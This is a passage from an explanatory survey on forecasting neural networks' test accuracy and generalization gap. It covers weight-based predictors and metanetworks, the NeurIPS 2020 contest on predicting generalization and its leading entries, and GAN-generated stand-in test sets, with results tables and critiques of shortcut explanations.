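Across datasets, τ ranges from 0.60 to 0.80. Ignoring ties, the predictor therefore puts 80% to 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. It has no access to the new dataset, but the architecture, the ranges of the settings and the length of training are the same in all four collections. A learning rate that ruins training on digits may well ruin it on house numbers too, so some of the transfer could come from recognizing such failures.

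Unterthiner and colleagues next tested a different architecture, using the 216 CIFAR-10 ResNets from the 2018 margin study, which come in three widths with 72 networks each. A ResNet has too many layers for the 56-number summary, so they used only the 14 statistics of the last layer, which can be computed for any classifier. They compared the result with a simple baseline that ranked the networks by training accuracy.

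| ResNet width | τ, weight-based predictor | τ, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| ×2 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ×4 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The predictor does better than chance at every width, even though it uses only 14 numbers and was fitted to tiny networks trained on grayscale images. But training accuracy does much better, and a developer can get it with almost no effort. At the largest width, the predictor orders about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with about 82% for training accuracy.

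### Training accuracy as a shortcut

Unterthiner and colleagues also compared the predictions with the ResNets' training accuracy. The agreement (0.30 and 0.62) was slightly closer than with test accuracy at the two smaller widths, and much closer at the largest (0.50, against 0.32 for test accuracy). They suspected that the predictor had learned to estimate training accuracy as a proxy for test accuracy.

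The networks in the Small CNN Zoo are so small that they hardly overfit, even when they train on a tenth of the examples, so their training and test accuracy are nearly equal. A predictor fitted to them can therefore do well by predicting training accuracy, and it has no way to learn how the two differ. On ResNets that fit all their training pictures but differ in test accuracy, a predictor of training accuracy gives every network the same forecast.

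The same fact limits what the R² of 0.984 can show about the generalization gap. Suppose test accuracy in a population has a standard deviation of 15 points, while the gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. Using each network's exact training accuracy as the forecast would then give a typical error of 1 point and an R² of 1 − 1/225, or 0.996, even though the forecast contains no estimate of the gap. Unterthiner and colleagues similarly thought that their zoo might yield insights into how networks train, but was less likely to lead directly to a deeper understanding of generalization.

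### Reordering three neurons

Much of the later research starts from a property of weights that the 2020 predictors did not build in: very different lists of weights can describe the same network. A layer with three neurons is enough to show it. Let the input be a single number x. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight, adds its bias and replaces a negative result with zero (this last step is the ReLU activation). The network then multiplies each neuron's value by an output weight and adds up the three products. For x = 2:

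| Neuron | Input weight | Bias | Value | Output weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The output is 6 + 3 − 4 = 5. If we list the neurons in the order C, A, B, the input weights change from (1, 2, −1) to (−1, 1, 2), and the biases and output weights change order in the same way. The products are now −4, 6 and 3, and their sum is still 5. Reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum.

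In matrix form, let W₁ and b be the weights and biases into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it, σ the activation and P a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

W₂ σ(W₁x + b) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x + Pb)

because σ acts on each neuron separately and PᵀP leaves every vector unchanged. Three neurons have 3! = 6 orders. A network in the Small CNN Zoo has three layers of 16 filters, and reordering the filters gives (16!)³, or roughly 10⁴⁰, lists of weights for one and the same function. A predictor that takes the raw list as input has to learn that all of them deserve the same forecast.

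The 56 statistics avoid this problem, since a mean or a quartile does not depend on order. But they also lose information that affects the output. If we swap only the input weights of A and B and leave the biases and output weights in place, the values become 4, 1 and 2, and the output becomes 12 + 1 − 4 = 9. The network now computes a different function, although every layer's mean, variance and quartiles are the same as before.

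Shuffling each layer's weights in this way would normally destroy the accuracy of a trained network with thousands of weights, but a predictor based on layer statistics would still make the same prediction as before. This is strong evidence that the statistics do not make a network accurate. They predict accuracy because certain distributions of weights usually accompany good accuracy in networks that have not been altered since training.

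The predictor with access to all 4,970 weights was not much more sensitive to their order. When Unterthiner and colleagues permuted parameters within the convolutional layers, its predictions changed by less than 5 percentage points on average. Permuting the last layer changed them by 6 points, and mixing weights from different layers changed them by more than 11.

### Representations learned without test results

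Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth tried to replace hand-picked statistics with learned features in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Neural Network Weights for Model Characteristic Prediction* (2021). They trained an encoder to compress a network's weights into a short list of numbers, and a decoder to reconstruct the weights from that list. They also made altered copies of each network by reordering neurons, erasing some weights or adding a little noise. They trained the encoder to give similar lists to copies of the same network and dissimilar lists to different networks. They used test results only afterwards, to fit a linear regression that predicts accuracy or other properties from the lists.

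Of the three alterations, reordering helped most. On a toy collection of networks with 100 weights, one version of the method reconstructed unseen networks with an R² of 0.49 without alterations, 0.73 with reordering alone and 0.84 with all three.

Schürholt and colleagues also studied how the choice of networks affects prediction. They trained several collections of digit classifiers, each classifier with 2,464 weights. The table compares three of these collections, using linear regression on the raw weights, on layer statistics and on the learned representation.

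| What varies in the collection | Target | Raw weights | Statistics | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | accuracy | 0.913 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| | gap | 0.569 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| Settings, with a fixed seed | accuracy | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.895 |
| | gap | 0.553 | 0.421 | 0.619 |
| Settings, with random seeds | accuracy | −0.06 | 0.601 | 0.857 |
| | gap | −0.36 | 0.311 | 0.549 |

(All scores are R² on networks from the same collection.)

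Raw weights fail to predict accuracy once both the settings and the random seeds vary. With a fixed seed, networks start from related weights, so the fifth filter in one network has something in common with the fifth filter in another. Varying the seed removes that correspondence. Schürholt and colleagues describe the Small CNN Zoo as having a fixed seed, which may help explain why raw weights predicted accuracy so well there.

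The generalization gap is harder to predict than accuracy in every row. With the learned representation, R² falls from 0.895 for accuracy to 0.619 for the gap in one collection, and from 0.857 to 0.549 in another. Small gaps are noisy, which lowers R² on its own, but the drop is also consistent with the suspicion that weight-based predictors mostly detect how well a network has fitted its task.

Differences in training stage probably also contribute to the near-perfect scores for predicting accuracy in the first collection. The collection includes copies of each network saved at different stages of training, and the learned representation predicts the stage with an R² of 0.973. Since accuracy rises during training, a predictor that can identify the stage can use it to estimate accuracy.

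### Predictors with the symmetry built in

Other methods guarantee that reordering a network's neurons does not change its predicted accuracy. Researchers call these predictors metanetworks because they are neural networks that take other networks as input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* says they arose when researchers realized that predictors for pretrained weights should respect such symmetries, which theorists had earlier studied for their own sake.

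The most flexible design turns the network into a graph, with a node for each neuron and a connection for each weight. Every node starts with a few numbers computed from its bias. In each round, a node receives a message from each neighbor, computed from the neighbor's numbers and the weight on their connection. The node adds up these messages and uses the sum to update its own numbers. After several rounds, the metanetwork pools all the nodes' numbers to compute a forecast. Because each step adds up contributions regardless of order, all six versions of the three-neuron layer would receive the same forecast.

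Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, compared several of these methods on the ReLU networks in the Small CNN Zoo. They also tested a second symmetry, the rescaling of weights between layers that had led Jiang and colleagues to normalize their margins. To do this, they added versions of the networks with neurons rescaled by random factors of up to 10,000.

| Predictor | τ, original networks | τ, with rescaled neurons |
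|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (2020 method) | 0.915 | 0.516 |
| Built for reordering, first version | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Built for reordering, second version | 0.926 | 0.601 |
| Built for reordering and rescaling | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| Tran and colleagues | 0.926 | 0.924 |

The right-hand column shows that the statistics-based predictor ranks networks much less well after rescaling, even though rescaling doesn't change how a network behaves. Ordinary training does not produce such extreme rescaling, so this weakness matters less in practice than in an argument about causes. Rescaling changes the size of the weights but not the test accuracy, so accuracy cannot depend on the size of the weights as such.

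On the original networks, τ rises only slightly, from 0.915 with the 2020 statistics to 0.926, which means about 96.3% of pairs are in the right order instead of 95.8%. Results for the CIFAR-10 part of the zoo look similar. *Interfaces and Modules*, from October 2026, reports 0.933 for its own method and 0.941 as the best published score. The trees of Unterthiner and colleagues had reached 0.93 on grayscale CIFAR-10 networks in 2020, although the subsets and splits may differ. The benchmark leaves little room for improvement, and some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because many networks in the zoo sit close to 10% accuracy and differ by little more than sampling error.

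Tran and colleagues also ranked small transformers, the architecture behind language models, trained to classify digits or news articles. The new method's τ was 0.911 for digits and 0.914 for news across all networks, and 0.892 and 0.896 among networks with at least 80% accuracy. The layer statistics fell further behind in the more accurate group, with 0.856 and 0.812. These results give some evidence that weight-based predictors do more than separate failed networks from working ones. However, the test networks came from the same two collections as those used for fitting. The published comparison also concerns accuracy, so it does not show whether the method can distinguish networks that overfit from those that do not.

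### Larger networks and unfamiliar architectures

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (November 2026) introduced model zoos of more realistically sized networks, including ResNets with about 11 million weights and vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches) with about 21 million. At this scale, processing a graph with a connection for every weight takes a lot of computation. The method therefore processes individual neurons only briefly, then merges each layer's neurons into one node and continues on the much smaller graph. The table gives τ for test accuracy, with the best of the hierarchical versions in the last column.

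| Collection | Held-out networks | Layer statistics | Ordinary graph | Hierarchical graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 | same collection | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| Same, fitted on a tenth of the data | same collection | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.860 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | same collection | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Vision transformers of varied design | new architectures | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.863 |

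The merged graph helps most when there are few networks to learn from or when the networks are large. Part of its lead on the 21-million-weight transformers is due to an ordinary graph metanetwork with more than one round of messages not fitting in the GPU's memory.

The last row is the most demanding test because the architectures being ranked were not used to fit the predictor. They were still vision transformers within the size range used for fitting (2 to 48 million weights). The simple statistics still gave a fairly good ranking, with a τ of 0.795, but their R² was only 0.554, compared with 0.962 for the hierarchical method. A new architecture apparently shifts the values predicted from these statistics but leaves them in a reasonable order.

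*Interfaces and Modules* separated architectures more strictly. Its zoo contains 1,200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, 12 for each of 100 architectures. All 12 networks of an architecture stay on the same side of the split. The score is the average τ within each architecture, so predicting which architectures are generally better does not raise it. The target is test loss averaged over clean, blurred and noisy images.

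On seven unseen architectures similar in size to those used for fitting, the new method reached a τ of 0.797, compared with 0.546 for the best alternative. On eight architectures larger than any used for fitting, it reached 0.754, compared with 0.580. Neither gap is small enough to dismiss, even though each result comes from a single training run of the predictor.

It is less clear what the predictor detected. The 12 networks of each architecture combine four amounts of training data with three learning rates. Suppose more data always led to a lower loss, and a predictor could detect only how much data a network had trained on. Of the 66 pairs among 12 networks, 54 differ in the amount of data. The predictor would order those pairs correctly and the other 12 at random. Its expected τ would be 54/66, or about 0.82, higher than any score above.

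Real losses will not follow the amount of data so neatly, but a predictor could still rank networks well within an architecture by identifying only the training recipe. The main comparison does not test this explanation, because the alternatives in it are all weight-based predictors too. A predictor given the amount of data and the learning rate directly would be an informative baseline, as it was for the Small CNN Zoo.

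### From narrow networks to wide ones

Fitting a predictor on small networks and using it on large ones would save the most computation. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, examined when this is possible for networks that differ in width, the number of neurons per layer. They started from another way in which different weights can describe the same function. Splitting neuron A in the three-neuron layer into two copies, each with an output weight of 1.5 instead of 3, gives products of 3, 3, 3 and −4, which still sum to 5. But the layer now has four neurons, so a metanetwork that adds up messages from all neurons may give the network a different forecast.

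Ma and colleagues made two changes. The first replaces the metanetwork's sums with averages and rescales the weights by the number of inputs, which guarantees that copying neurons doesn't change the forecast. The second has the metanetwork use the weights only in matrix multiplication, as the original network does. Weights that describe nearly the same function then receive nearly the same forecast.

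The experiments fitted predictors on networks of one small width and tested them on wider networks trained from scratch. The experiments on test accuracy used CIFAR-10 and house-number classifiers. Each change improved the predictions at larger widths, but scores still declined when the wide networks used the usual defaults. Scores stayed almost level, at up to 42 times the original width, only when the wide networks used maximal-update parameterization, which prescribes how the starting weights and learning rates should change with width so that narrow and wide networks train alike.

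Ma and colleagues proved a matching theorem for fully connected networks. It concerns a predictor fitted to networks of one width and applied to networks of any larger width. Under the special scheme, and with some conditions on the quantity to be predicted, the difference between the predictor's errors at the two widths shrinks to zero as the smaller width grows, because networks of all widths approach a common limit. This explains why a predictor's accuracy carries over from narrow to wide networks, but not why the networks themselves generalize.

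It also makes the dependence on the training recipe explicit. If wide networks train in a way unrelated to narrow ones, no predictor can transfer from one to the other. Ma and colleagues leave transfer between networks of different depth as an open question.

### Learning from public model hubs

Training a zoo of networks for every new architecture takes a lot of compute, but websites such as Hugging Face offer large numbers of trained networks. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) downloaded 2,000 image models of many designs for training, and their whole collection holds 171 billion weights. Documentation was often missing, and about a third of the models had names that did not indicate their architecture, so they trained an encoder and decoder that need no labels. They also stopped reordering neurons, because they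 could not know which reorderings were valid for an undocumented network.

They used three published zoos of ResNets to test whether the resulting representation contains information about accuracy. For each zoo, they fitted a linear regression on 70 of 100 networks and kept the other 30 for validation and testing. The table compares the R² of this representation with that of one learned from a CIFAR-10 zoo.

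| ResNets trained on | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 zoo | Accuracy: public models | Gap: CIFAR-10 zoo | Gap: public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.956 | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.874 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.888 | 0.851 |

The representation from public models does worse on all three zoos, though only slightly on two of them. Falk and colleagues designed it mainly for generating new weights, and prediction was a secondary test. Although the representation is built without zoos, the regression still needs networks with known test results from each zoo.

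Training time may confound the scores for the generalization gap, which otherwise look the most encouraging in this line of work because these ResNets, unlike the Small CNN Zoo, overfit. The data pool seven snapshots of each network, taken between the first and the 25th pass through the training data. Accuracy typically rises over that period, and the gap tends to open as a network starts to fit its training examples more closely than new ones. The representation from public models predicts the number of passes with an R² between 0.90 and 0.97, so a predictor that only estimated how long each network had trained might do well on both targets. Scoring the final snapshots alone would show whether the predictors can do more than that.

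### Forecasting the end of a training run

When several runs have all reached the same point in training, a predictor can't use a network's age to forecast its final accuracy. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (November 2026) studied this kind of forecast on nine zoos of convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. The predictors received the accuracy and loss so far, statistics of the weights, or representations from SANE, which succeeded the 2021 encoder and cuts the weights of large networks into short segments. All snapshots of a run were used either for fitting or for testing, so the test runs were new, but they came from the same zoo as the runs used for fitting.

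Weight statistics best predicted accuracy five passes ahead, while the SANE representations best predicted final accuracy. A practical test applied these forecasts to recorded runs. Every five passes, the procedure ranked the remaining runs by predicted accuracy and permanently stopped the lowest. Ranking by current accuracy may eliminate the run that would have finished best, because a run that starts slowly can overtake the leaders later.

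The forecasts helped more when the runs differed more. In the uniform zoos, final accuracies had a standard deviation of less than 1 point, and keeping the runs with the highest current accuracy preserved a network almost as good as the best. Late in training, current error had been an equally strong baseline for Hofmann and Mäder's forecasts of final error. The spread was much larger in the ResNet and vision transformer zoos, for example 16.1 points for ResNets on Tiny ImageNet and 22.8 points for vision transformers on CIFAR-10. In those zoos, current accuracy was a poorer guide, and the forecasts of final accuracy nearly always preserved a network close to the best.

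These forecasts can help a developer decide which training runs to stop. They do not show how slow-starting runs that recover differ from those that don't, or which setting would have let a failed run recover.

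## Contests on hidden networks and stand-ins for a test set

Researchers who propose a predictor usually also choose the networks it is tested on, and they can keep adjusting the method until the results look good. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues organized a contest at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, in which entrants predicted the generalization gaps of networks they had never seen. The top three entries all relied on altered copies of the training pictures. Later researchers generated whole artificial test sets.

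### Rules of the contest

Each entry was code that took one trained network and its training data and returned a single number, meant to be larger for networks with a larger gap. The organizers ran the code on their own server, without internet access, and planned for an average of about five minutes per network. The code could read a network's weights, depth and width, but had no information about the optimizer or about dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

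The contest used 550 convolutional networks in eight sets. Entrants could download two of the sets. Two more stayed hidden, but entrants could repeatedly submit code to be tested on them and see the scores on a leaderboard. Scores on the other four sets alone determined the winners. The contest opened on July 14, 2020, and its final phase ran from October 22 to November 1, according to its CodaLab submission page, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020).

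The networks in a set shared a dataset and a general design but differed in settings such as depth, width, dropout and batch size. Nearly all had training accuracy close to 100%, so the gap was almost the same as the test error. The organizers did not expect the 150 downloadable networks to be enough to train a predictor. The contest therefore favored complexity measures with a fixed formula, although the rules also allowed fitted ones.

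### How the organizers scored entries

Kendall's τ, which would have been the obvious score, can be high for a measure that detects only one training setting. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of networks with three different depths, and deeper networks always generalize better. A measure that ranks networks by depth, and randomly within each depth, would order all pairs of different depth correctly. Its τ would be about 0.67, although it couldn't help choose between two networks of the same depth.

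The organizers instead used conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory. When two networks share certain settings, such as the learning rate and the depth, there is some uncertainty about which has the larger gap. The score is the share of that uncertainty removed by knowing which network received the larger number. The organizers calculated it for different choices of shared settings, kept the lowest result for each set of networks, and averaged these results over the sets.

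Published scores run from 0 to 100. If either network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that orders 68% of pairs correctly scores about 10, one that orders 77% correctly scores about 22, and one that orders 90% correctly scores about 53. A measure that orders every pair wrongly would also score 100, because the score doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship.

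The weakest of the organizers' baselines was the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many examples a type of network could label in every possible way. It depends only on the architecture, and Natekar and Sharma (2020) report in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* that it scored 0 on both public sets. In their tests, sharpness (how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly) scored 15.85 on the house-number networks but only 1.77 on the CIFAR-10 networks. Two measures that combine margins with the size of the weights scored between 1.5 and 5.2.

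In the contest forum thread *explain the baseline behavior*, an entrant posting as charlesmartin14 (2020) questioned what these scores meant. Sharpness had a τ between 0.49 and 0.82 within groups of similar CIFAR-10 networks, but its contest score on the whole set was only 0.5. Training accuracy, which should carry no information if every network fits its training data perfectly, scored 8.1 on the CIFAR-10 networks and 7.2 on the house-number networks, a higher average than any supplied baseline.

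Jiang replied that some networks had stopped slightly short of 100% training accuracy, though all should be above 99%. charlesmartin14 pointed out that an entry might win by exploiting the few training pictures a network got wrong, which would be "a completely different problem than asking why things actually generalize". Jiang answered that any approach within the rules was acceptable, and that a similar measure had done poorly on the hidden networks.

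### The top three entries

The winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, multiplies two numbers. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how tightly the representations of each class cluster at a given layer. For two classes, it is

(spread of class A + spread of class B) / (distance between their centers)

If the spreads are 2 and 3 and the centers are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.5. The entry averages this ratio over pairs of classes. Because it is a ratio, it does not depend on the scale of the representations, which helps when comparing networks of different designs.

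The second number comes from a variant of mixup, a technique that blends pairs of pictures. Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training pictures from the same class, pixel by pixel, and measured how often the network misclassified the blends. The final measure is the index multiplied by this error rate, so an index of 0.5 and an error rate of 4% would give 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. They motivated both parts by analogy with human vision, since people can recognize an object despite changes in its appearance. They did not test whether training a network to form tighter clusters would make it generalize better.

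*Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) describes the entry that came second. This entry alters training pictures in several ways and adds up penalties. If the predicted class stays the same, the penalty is the drop in the network's confidence. If the class changes, the penalty is a fixed number that depends on the alteration: 6 for a mirror image, 12 for a mirror image with stronger colors, and 3 for a version reduced to its edges. Aithal and colleagues wanted to penalize mistakes on mild alterations most, but they set the exact numbers by trial.

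The third-placed entry is based on which training examples lie close together inside the network. In *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020) blended training images with mixup, recorded their representations at the second-to-last layer, and linked each representation to its nearest neighbor. The measure is larger when more of these links join different classes. They used blended images because even a badly overfitted network may separate its original training examples almost perfectly.

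The table gives the contest scores by set. Most scores for the second-placed entry come from a comparison by Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, which leaves out flowers and pets. (This is not the group behind the random-label experiment.)

| Phase | Training data | Natekar and Sharma | Aithal and colleagues | Lassance and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
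| Public | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 52.59 | 6.07 |
| Public | House numbers | 32.05 | 20.62 | 6.44 |
| Leaderboard | CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 31.79 | 57.81 | 15.42 |
| Leaderboard | CINIC-10, without it | 15.92 | 24.89 | 10.66 |
| Final | Flowers | 43.99 | – | 13.90 |
| Final | Pets | 12.59 | – | 7.56 |
| Final | Fashion items | 9.24 | 13.79 | 16.23 |
| Final | CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 25.86 | 11.30 | 2.28 |
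| | Average of the final four | 22.92 | 10.16 | 9.99 |

(The leaderboard scores of Lassance and colleagues are for a slower version of their entry. Aithal and colleagues give their own final average as 10.6.)

The winning average of 22.92 corresponds to ordering only about 77% of pairs correctly. Scores vary widely between sets. The winning formula gave no information about the CIFAR-10 networks that every entrant could download, and the third-placed entry beat it on fashion items.

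### From the public networks to the hidden ones

Results on the networks available for tuning were a poor guide to the final ranking. Natekar and Sharma also tried two measures based on margins, one computed on blended pictures and the other on pictures altered in color, contrast and position. These averaged 38.9 and 35.0 on the two leaderboard sets, well above the winning formula's 23.9, but only 13.9 and 9.3 on the final sets.

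Some of the high scores on the public networks came from tuning. When Natekar and Sharma computed the Davies–Bouldin index on its own for the public CIFAR-10 networks, it scored 1.76 at the first layer and 25.22 at the third layer from the end. They chose the later layer knowing those architectures, and used the first layer for the version meant to work everywhere. The winning formula has no fitted coefficients, but its design reflects choices they made while looking at public scores.

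Aithal and colleagues tuned their entry more directly, choosing its penalties empirically. Changing the penalties between two submissions raised their public score from 33.67 to 41.8 but their final score only from 9.16 to 10.6. The eighth-place entry, described in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (Mežnar and Škrlj, 2020), used an automatic search to find the combination of simple measures that worked best on the supplied networks.

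Lassance and colleagues report the clearest failure. One of their early measures, which took the worst value over the last three layers and didn't use blended pictures, averaged 32.6 on the public sets but only 0.37 on the leaderboard sets. They switched to a simpler measure with blended pictures, which scored 11.22 and 13.04, respectively. To be sure of finishing in time, they then cut the number of nearest-neighbor graphs per network from 80 to one, which lowered the public score to 6.26. The entry used at most 7% of the allotted time on three of the four final sets, so they may have given up accuracy unnecessarily.

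The second-placed entry's score may have declined partly because the organizers trained some networks on altered pictures, a practice called data augmentation. They did this for three of the four final sets (flowers, pets and CIFAR-10), but not for the public or leaderboard sets. Natekar and Sharma had warned that a network's error on altered pictures depends on whether it saw similar alterations in training. A network trained on mirror images, for example, will usually classify them well even if it generalizes poorly in other respects. Augmentation can't explain all of the decline, since the entry also did badly on fashion items, where the networks were trained without it.

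The ranking also depends on which sets count. Judging from its final average, the second-placed entry scored about 8 on flowers and pets. Its average over all eight sets would then be about 25, compared with 21.4 for the winner. That lead comes entirely from sets that were available while Aithal and colleagues were tuning, so the organizers had good reason to ignore those sets.

*Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021) describes the contest's results and the leading solutions. In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022), Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues report that the entries fell into three groups: measures from theoretical generalization bounds, measures based on data augmentation, and measures based on representations inside the network. Only the last two groups produced winners, which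 Ballester and colleagues took as a sign that the bounds are still far from practical use.

### Accuracy as pictures change by degrees

After the contest, the organizers released all eight sets, and other researchers tried to improve on the winning scores. The winners had tested only one strength of blending, an equal mix of two pictures. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) instead increased the blend gradually from 0% to 50% and recorded how the network's accuracy fell.

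To summarize the resulting curve, they borrowed from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Let s run from 0 for the original picture to 1 for the strongest blend, and let a(s) be the accuracy at that strength. Their Gi-score then works out as

Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − a(s)) (1 − s) ds

The factor (1 − s) gives more weight to errors on slightly altered pictures. Suppose two networks both have 60% accuracy on the strongest blends. The first drops to 60% as soon as blending begins, and its score is 0.4. The second stays at 100% until halfway and then drops to 60%, and its score is 0.1. The winning entry's blending test would give them the same score. Schiff and colleagues found pairs of real networks with nearly the same accuracy on the equal mix, although their gaps differed and their curves fell at different rates.

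When Schiff and colleagues blended pictures within a class, the Gi-score averaged 21.41 over the eight sets, nearly the same as the winning formula's 21.43. It did better on house numbers (41.75 against 32.05) and worse on the networks trained on CINIC-10. A combination of the Gi-score and the equal-mix error averaged 23.62. These comparisons favor the newer method, because Schiff and colleagues could try many versions on networks whose results were already public. They had also tried other alterations, such as random noise, and kept blending because it predicted the gaps best.

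Schiff and colleagues also tested the Gi-score on new networks, this time predicting the gap on altered test pictures. They trained ResNets and VGG networks (a plainer convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, then rotated the test pictures, shifted them or changed their colors. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the Gi-score predicted the gap better than two simpler summaries of accuracy on altered training pictures. For ResNets on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, it scored 41.54 and the better alternative scored 27.99. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of why the scores work or when they would rank networks correctly.

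### Patterns of correlation between neurons

Ballester and colleagues studied how neurons in a network vary together. They ran 2,000 training pictures through each network, recorded every neuron's activation, and defined the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. Neurons that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, and uncorrelated neurons are at distance 1.

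Ballester and colleagues then used topological data analysis, which studies the shape of a set of points. The method links all neurons that are closer together than some threshold, then raises the threshold. As it rises, separate groups of neurons merge, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the thresholds at which these events occur and uses their averages and standard deviations as features for a linear regression. Because the calculation is slow, they applied it to samples of 3,000 neurons and combined the results of 20 samples per network.

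They tested the method on the two public sets by fitting the regression on half of the networks in each and predicting the gaps of the other half. For comparison, they fitted regressions to the measures from the contest's top three entries. They scored the predictions by R².

| Features from | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Natekar and Sharma | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Aithal and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.89 |
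| Lassance and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Ballester and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The topological features came second on both sets, but each result was the best from many combinations of features, and the best combination was different for each set. Choosing the best result this way gives the method an advantage over entries with a fixed formula.

Network depth is a more serious problem. When Ballester and colleagues plotted the features, the networks clustered by their number of convolutional layers or blocks, and they note that depth also strongly influences the gap. A regression could therefore reach a high R² largely by using the features as a proxy for depth, which is the shortcut that the contest's score was designed to rule out. However, they also found that among networks of equal depth, those whose neurons were less correlated and whose merging thresholds varied less tended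 to perform better.

Their explanation is that weakly correlated neurons have learned more varied features, which makes the network more expressive and so should help it generalize. The last step is doubtful. An expressive network can also fit random labels, so expressiveness alone does not make a small generalization gap more likely. They suggest using the finding to regularize training, and that experiment would test the explanation much more directly than another regression.

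### Test pictures from a generative model

Mouton and colleagues describe artificial test sets as an extreme version of testing networks on altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues created theirs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, a generator to produce artificial pictures and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones.

The method trains a GAN on the same labelled pictures as the classifier, uses the generator to produce new pictures of each class, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. That accuracy serves as the forecast of test accuracy, so the method needs no coefficients fitted to other networks and no real test pictures.

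On CIFAR-10 classifiers with many architectures, the forecasts had an R² of 0.804 and a τ of 0.851. On Tiny ImageNet, they had an R² of 0.918 and a τ of 0.803. Zhang and colleagues used one GAN per dataset for all the classifiers, so they did not have to adapt the method to each architecture.

They also used the three DEMOGEN populations from the 2018 margin study. After they corrected the forecasts with a fitted straight line, the cross-validated R² was 0.995 for the convolutional networks, 0.921 for the CIFAR-10 ResNets and 0.993 for the CIFAR-100 ResNets. Jiang and colleagues had reached 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 with 20 margin features. Without the correction, the forecasts had an R² between 0.928 and 0.995.

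On the contest's networks, the prediction was the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the artificial pictures. The table shows the contest scores.

| Training data | Winning entry | Gi-score, blends within a class | GAN pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 62.62 |
| House numbers | 32.05 | 41.75 | 34.72 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 31.79 | 22.97 | 52.80 |
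| CINIC-10, without it | 15.92 | 11.46 | 53.56 |
| Fashion items | 9.24 | 5.10 | 30.25 |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 25.86 | 30.54 | 33.51 |
| Average | 19.14 | 18.78 | 44.58 |

(Zhang and colleagues list 25.22 and 22.19 for the winners on the first two sets, but those scores belong to the Davies–Bouldin index tuned for these sets, not to the winning formula.)

An average of 44.58 corresponds to ordering about 87% of pairs correctly, a large improvement on the contest entries. But the table covers only six sets. Zhang and colleagues left out flowers and pets because those datasets were small and had very uneven classes, and a standard GAN did not train well on them. This is a serious limitation because scarce data are one of the main reasons to want a substitute for a test set. Zhang and colleagues also knew which datasets they were working with and could use ready-made GANs for CIFAR-10,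 whereas the entrants' code had to work on unfamiliar data.

The forecasts also depend on how the GAN is trained. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Zhang and colleagues cropped and flipped the real pictures before showing them to the discriminator. For classifiers trained without such augmentation, accuracy on the artificial pictures then differed substantially from test accuracy. The problem disappeared when the GAN was trained without augmentation.

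Surprisingly, pictures made by GANs can be good substitutes for test data. GANs often produce only a small part of the variety in real pictures, and their discriminators can often still recognize the artificial ones at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that GAN pictures are of limited use for training ResNets.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the classifiers' representations. For each class, they compared the average and spread of the representations of training, test and artificial pictures. In all 216 CIFAR-10 ResNets from DEMOGEN, the artificial pictures were closer to the test pictures than the training pictures were. In the 162 ResNets with at least 97% training accuracy, the artificial pictures were also closer to the test pictures than to the training pictures, although the GAN had learned only from the training pictures.

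This is a partial explanation. A classifier that has fitted its training pictures almost perfectly may represent them differently from any picture it has not seen, whether real or artificial. But the forecasts also require the artificial pictures to be about as difficult as real test pictures, and being unfamiliar does not make them so. Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains this, and they would not be surprised if the method failed on less popular architectures. Even a complete theory of why the artificial pictures work would not explain why one classifier makes fewer mistakes on them than another.

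### Disagreement between two training runs

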